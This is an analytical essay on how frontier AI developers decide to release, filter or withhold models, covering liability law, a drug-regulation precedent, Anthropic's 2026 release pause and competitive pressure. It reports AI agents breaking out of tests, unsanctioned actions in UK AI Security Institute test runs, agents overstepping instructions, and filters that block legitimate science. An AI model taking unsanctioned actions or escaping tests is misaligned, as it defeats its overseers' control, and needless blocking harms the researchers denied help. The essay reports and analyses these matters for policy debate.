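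A separate rule covers products that nobody knows how to make safe. A comment in the 1965 *Restatement* calls them unavoidably unsafe, citing the early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious injury but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. The vaccine's maker isn't strictly liable for those injuries if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings. Courts disagree about whether this protects all prescription drugs or only some. Under the 1998 version's narrower rule for prescription drugs, a drug's design is defective only if well-informed doctors would not prescribe it to any class of patients. A drug that is too dangerous for most people can therefore stay on sale for the few who need it.

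Product liability law fits AI models imperfectly. American courts have not settled whether a model is a product, although a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead in 2025. A new EU directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026.

A bigger difficulty is that the victims of misuse haven't consented to the risk. Someone who takes a risky vaccine is warned of the risk and gets the protection, but a warning about a model that could help engineer a virus would reach only the attacker. The case for tolerating unavoidable danger is therefore weaker for models that third parties can misuse.

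Liability law will also lead a company that thinks mainly about lawsuits to block too much. A person injured with a model's help may be able to sue, but a scientist whose work a filter blocked almost certainly can't. Under the risk-utility test, lost usefulness matters only as a defence for a developer that has already been sued.

### Alosetron, withdrawn and brought back

Drug regulation offers a closer precedent for moving between general release, withholding and vetted access. In February 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved alosetron (Lotronex) for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Some patients then developed severe complications of constipation or ischaemic colitis, in which reduced blood flow damages the bowel. By November the FDA had reviewed 70 serious cases, including three deaths, and the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew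 the drug that month.

Many patients wanted it back. Their illness rarely kills, but severe cases can make it hard to hold a job or leave home, and some had found nothing else that worked. They lobbied the FDA, and in June 2002 the agency allowed the drug back under restrictions:

- Doctors could prescribe it only for women with severe symptoms who had not responded to conventional treatment.
- Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme and attest that they understood the risks.
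- Patients signed an agreement with their doctor and received a written guide to the warning signs.
- Patients started on a lower dose.

Bowel injuries continued at a low rate among the much smaller number of patients who still took the drug. But under the restrictions, only the women with the most to gain faced this danger, and they were told when to stop taking the drug. The FDA later eased the programme.

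The alosetron case supports vetted access and shows that the checks can be fairly light. Doctors vouched for their own knowledge, and nobody inspected their clinics. That worked because a careless prescription harmed one patient at a time, and doctors could report the injury. A developer has good reason to check more strictly, because carelessly granting access to a biology model could harm thousands of strangers, perhaps without anyone tracing the attack to the model. Severely ill patients went without alosetron for about 18 months between its withdrawal and return, although a restricted programme could in principle have started much sooner.

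### One biology model under every test

A hypothetical model can coach a novice through making a known pathogen but can't replace a world-leading specialist. It has reached Anthropic's lower biology threshold and OpenAI's High level. Its yearly benefit is 100 and its added harm without safeguards is 300, in the units of the earlier model.

The numbers in this example are invented. The developer has built a broad filter that blocks most professional biology. It prevents 95% of the harm and removes 10% of the benefit. A narrower filter, aimed only at known weapons, would prevent 90% of the harm and remove 2% of the benefit. The developer could also keep the broad filter and exempt vetted biologists, which would restore 5 units of benefit and add 2 units of harm.

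| Option | Benefit kept | Harm let through | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Narrow filter | 98 | 30 | +68 |
| Blunt filter | 90 | 15 | +75 |
| Blunt filter with vetted exemptions | 95 | 17 | **+78** |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow every option in the table, as long as the developer publishes what the laws require and follows its own framework. A developer that had promised strong biology safeguards would break the law by releasing the model without a filter, while one that had promised very little might not. Anthropic's leaked bill might not block even the unfiltered model if the government couldn't show that the catastrophe was imminent.

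The Code of Practice and the company policies rule out the unfiltered model. Which of the other versions the company can release depends on its limit for remaining harm. With a limit of 16 units, the blunt filter passes, but the vetted exemptions, which are the best option, fail by one unit. With a limit of 40, all three guarded versions pass. OpenAI's preference for the least disruptive measure would then favour the narrow filter, which keeps the most benefit but has the lowest net value of the three. Anthropic's risk-benefit judgement would give little reason to choose between them, because all three leave the company in much the same position.

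Under the risk-utility test, someone harmed under the narrow filter could argue that the blunt filter was a reasonable alternative, because it prevents 15 more units of harm and loses 8 units of benefit. The narrow filter would probably be defective. The vetted exemptions would pass the test, since removing them would prevent 2 units of harm but lose 5 units of benefit. The rule for prescription drugs also supports the exemptions, because the stronger model does more good than harm for vetted biologists as a class.

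None of these rules requires a developer to release a model, so withholding it satisfies all of them, even though doing so is worth 78 units less than the best option. The FDA couldn't have forced Glaxo to bring alosetron back either. It could only set the terms on which it would allow the drug's return, and no American regulator can yet do that for an AI model.

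## Holding back while competitors release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had voluntarily stopped putting new frontier models on general release. It did so less than two weeks after Google gave Gemini 4 Neon a general release. A developer that holds back alone gives up sales, and it may protect nobody if the people it turns away can get the same help from a rival.

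### What Anthropic paused

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", which were below the standard it believes more capable models require. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the only sentence about the pause in an essay that mostly proposes legislation.

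The same essay announced a delay to training, and some reports ran the two together. CyberScoop's own summary gives the release pause a length of six weeks, which is the length of the training delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes the training delay as a pause in release. The essay contains four separate measures:

| Measure | What it holds back | Reason given | When it ends |
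|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | When they improve; no date |
| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No date |
| Training delay | Pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) of the next model | Protecting the weights from theft, better alignment | January at the earliest |
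| Waiting period, an experiment | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | Slowing AI that improves AI | 14 days after training |

The pause doesn't affect models already on sale. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on 9 November, so the pause probably began later. As with OpenAI's cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lose only the improvement over a recent model.

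Amodei's sentence doesn't mention false positives, but they may still be part of the reason for the pause. A developer whose classifier misses too much misuse can usually make it block more, as Anthropic did with biology when it launched Fable 5, but this time Anthropic chose to wait. Either its classifiers would let through too much misuse at any usable setting, or the necessary setting would block more legitimate work than the company would accept. False positives are a reason for the pause only in the second case, and Anthropic hasn't said which case applies.

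### How Google widened access to Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to security experts in its Fairwind programme. Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Argon was good at defensive work, and in early testing it found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google also designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*.

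Google said it would widen access once Argon was robust enough. It planned to strengthen the safeguards using feedback from the first testers. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would then get access. Paying developers would also be among the next to get it. Google gave no date and, in these reports, no test score that Argon would have to reach.

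The stages were short. Argon may have stayed with security experts for only about two weeks, since Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) dates the rollout of the Gemini 4 models from mid-October. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went to selected users on 28 October, and Neon became generally available on 18 November. Two weeks is long enough for testers to report jailbreaks but too short to reveal much about real misuse. By comparison, OpenAI left about three months between versions of GPT-2.

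Google and Anthropic applied the same kind of condition, but Google judged its safeguards good enough to release a new model, while Anthropic judged that its own were not. Outsiders can't tell whether Google has better filters, a less dangerous model or a lower standard.

### The argument that holding back alone fails

The argument has three steps:

1. Rivals will soon offer a comparable model, with weaker safeguards.
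2. Users, including malicious ones, will move to the rival.
3. The careful developer will lose money, staff and reputation, and with them its influence over how others build AI and how governments regulate it.

Anthropic accepted this argument in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's warning that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

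Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

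OpenAI's clause applies after a rival has released something, and the company has to say so publicly, whereas Anthropic changed its policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

The second step of the argument is weaker for misuse than it seems, because criminals will look for the supplier with the weakest filter whether or not the careful developer releases its model. Withholding the model therefore doesn't push them towards the rival.

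Honest users are different, because if they switch to a rival, they still face the risk of an agent overstepping its instructions. Suppose the careful developer's agent takes a harmful unauthorised action in 5 of every 1,000 tasks and the rival's in 15. If withholding sends more than a third of the tasks to the rival and the rest are not done, total harmful actions rise. For the November pause, the share of tasks going to the rival is probably much lower, since customers can stay with Fable 5.2.

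Specialists whose work the filters block do switch to other models, as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models refused to help them. But customers also leave over price. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese open-weight models cost American companies up to 30 times less, which would attract many of them even if American developers had no filters.

The evidence for the third step is also thin. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' sharply critical article *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the remark. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November in the largest public offering on record, and it still has the attention of governments and rivals. The company kept its influence despite one delay of about four months, but it might not have after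 a year's delay, and it was selling other strong models while it held Mythos back.

### What a few months are worth

One reply to the argument is that even a temporary delay helps defenders. The record of Mythos Preview supports this for companies that had access to the model and repair their own software, but much less for volunteer projects, which patched few of the flaws reported to them.

The November pause can gain only limited time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) gives his estimate of the lead over Chinese models as 6 to 12 months. That estimate may be too high, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index.

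Still, nothing Google or the Chinese companies have released is known to match what Anthropic is holding back. People familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said in late November that both had unreleased models far more capable than anything on sale. If so, few companies have the withheld abilities, and the pause is worth more than a comparison of products on sale suggests. But the sources are anonymous, and both companies benefit if people believe them.

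A delay also helps only if someone uses the time. The release pause gives Anthropic time to improve its classifiers. It gives outside defenders a head start only if some of them can use the withheld models, and the announcement doesn't mention such access.

### Whether rivals follow

The other hopeful reply is that one company's restraint can spread, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

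Companies did copy each other in 2026, though Anthropic was not always the first:

| Step | Who moved first | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the strongest hacking abilities for vetted users | Anthropic, April | OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra and Google with Argon, both in September |
| Pausing some training after agents broke out of tests | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own on 1 September |
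| Giving outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, 12 September | OpenAI agreed the same day |
| Holding back a new general release over safety | OpenAI, 28 September | Anthropic in November; Google released Neon |
| Allowing for rivals' weaker safeguards | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |

The first row is the best evidence that restraint spreads, but the US government was pushing in the same direction. It had taken Fable 5 offline in June and asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, and Google gave the government early access to Argon. Google might have restricted Argon even if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone. Companies can also copy a retreat from restraint, as in the last row.

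Evaluator access is the clearest case of one company copying another's safety commitment, because OpenAI responded within hours and had no legal duty to. Both companies then gave evaluators less access than promised. Mowshowitz praises both but finds that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call to slow down on the day he made it in September. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi both rejected the idea. Within ten weeks of Amodei's call, Google DeepMind had released four new models and Anthropic at least three. Amodei had asked for slower progress,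 not a halt to releases, so these launches don't contradict his proposal, but they make it hard to see what had slowed.

The release pause became public only five days ago, so it is too early to say whether anyone will copy it. On the same day, OpenAI asked every leading developer to commit to never building a superintelligence that people could not control. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI's statement had no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

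### An excuse that works for everyone

Any company can use the competition argument to justify releasing any model, because each can point to the others. Suppose five developers would each gain 10 units from releasing a dangerous model. The first release does 60 units of harm to the public, and each later one adds 5, because attackers can already use the first model. A developer that weighs public harm equally with its own gain will hold back if it expects the other four to hold back. If it expects even one of them to release, its own release would add only 5 units of harm, so it will release too. If all five expect another developer to release, they all release, causing 80 units of public harm for a combined private gain of 50.

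Each developer in the example reasons correctly from what it expects the others to do, so reliable information about the others would help, but better intentions wouldn't. It therefore matters that OpenAI's clause requires a rival's actual release, because a developer that acts on a forecast helps make the forecast true. OpenAI's version still has the weakness that GovAI identified, which is that a competitor's model is hard to measure.

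In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the same trap. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Amodei also considers voluntary commitments insufficient, because one company that ignores the standards can endanger the public even if all the others follow them. He proposes a law covering every leading American developer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the personal defence of Anthropic's new policy, concedes that neither the old version nor the new one could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

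Mowshowitz thinks this is too lenient on Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he notes that the policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks everyone should have to do. He argues that Anthropic should at least try to meet the industry-wide standard while it is ahead, since by its own account anything less is not enough to keep people safe.

Competition evidently does not make restraint impossible, since Anthropic paused in November. Amodei estimated that the company's lead was a few months at most, so its policy would probably have let it continue, but it stopped anyway. However, Anthropic can end the pause at will.

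### Critics who see self-interest

Many critics think the announcements serve Anthropic. Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case:

- Nobody outside the company saw the original date for training the next model, and nobody will see when training starts.
- Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed in October, as a risk to investors, that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. After the listing, the company presented a training delay as leadership on safety.
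- Fable 5.2 came out on schedule, ten days before the shares began trading.
- The proposed law would impose testing, embedded evaluators and waiting periods that a newly rich company can afford more easily than a challenger can.

Most of this concerns the training delay. The release pause is a little easier to check, because outsiders will notice if Anthropic launches a new frontier model, but they can't check whether it had one ready to sell. Tech Trenches itself believes Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

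Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have thought it costly. That is weak evidence about motive, because MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He says that rules only companies with many lawyers can follow let incumbents keep new competitors out, and that Amodei's essay doesn't explain who would restrain the officials in charge. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Le Pogam's objection is stronger for a well-funded laboratory trying to catch up.

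Regulatory capture doesn't explain the release pause well. A law might eventually hamper Anthropic's rivals, but until it passes, the pause costs Anthropic sales and costs Google nothing. In an exchange covered in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed other expensive choices, including delaying Mythos and using biology filters he considers very aggressive. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them.

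Other critics object that Anthropic does too little. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory, and that more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, partly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

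### Withheld models at work inside the company

Anthropic may still use a model internally while withholding it from customers. Its August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model, called only "Model 2", that staff were using. Withholding such a model stops customers from misusing it but leaves at least three other risks.

Outsiders can gain access to a withheld model. An unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had limited access to chosen partners. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, which is why Anthropic is building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

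The second is the model's own behaviour, since staff give it access to code and internal systems. In late July the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's limit on internal use of one frontier model addresses this risk, but a misuse classifier for customers does not.

A withheld model also helps to build its successor. METR, which spent almost three months inside Anthropic, reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speedup to AI doing AI research, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Withholding a model may even add to this risk if computing power that would have served customers goes to research instead.

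The 14-day waiting period slows the third risk only slightly. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by about two months. For now, Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt, and Tech Trenches objects that nobody has committed to checking its decisions.

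Unreleased models can also affect people who never use them. Nolan reported rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and kept their methods secret. Defenders gained time to change their systems, but they had to rely on the two companies to tell them about the danger.
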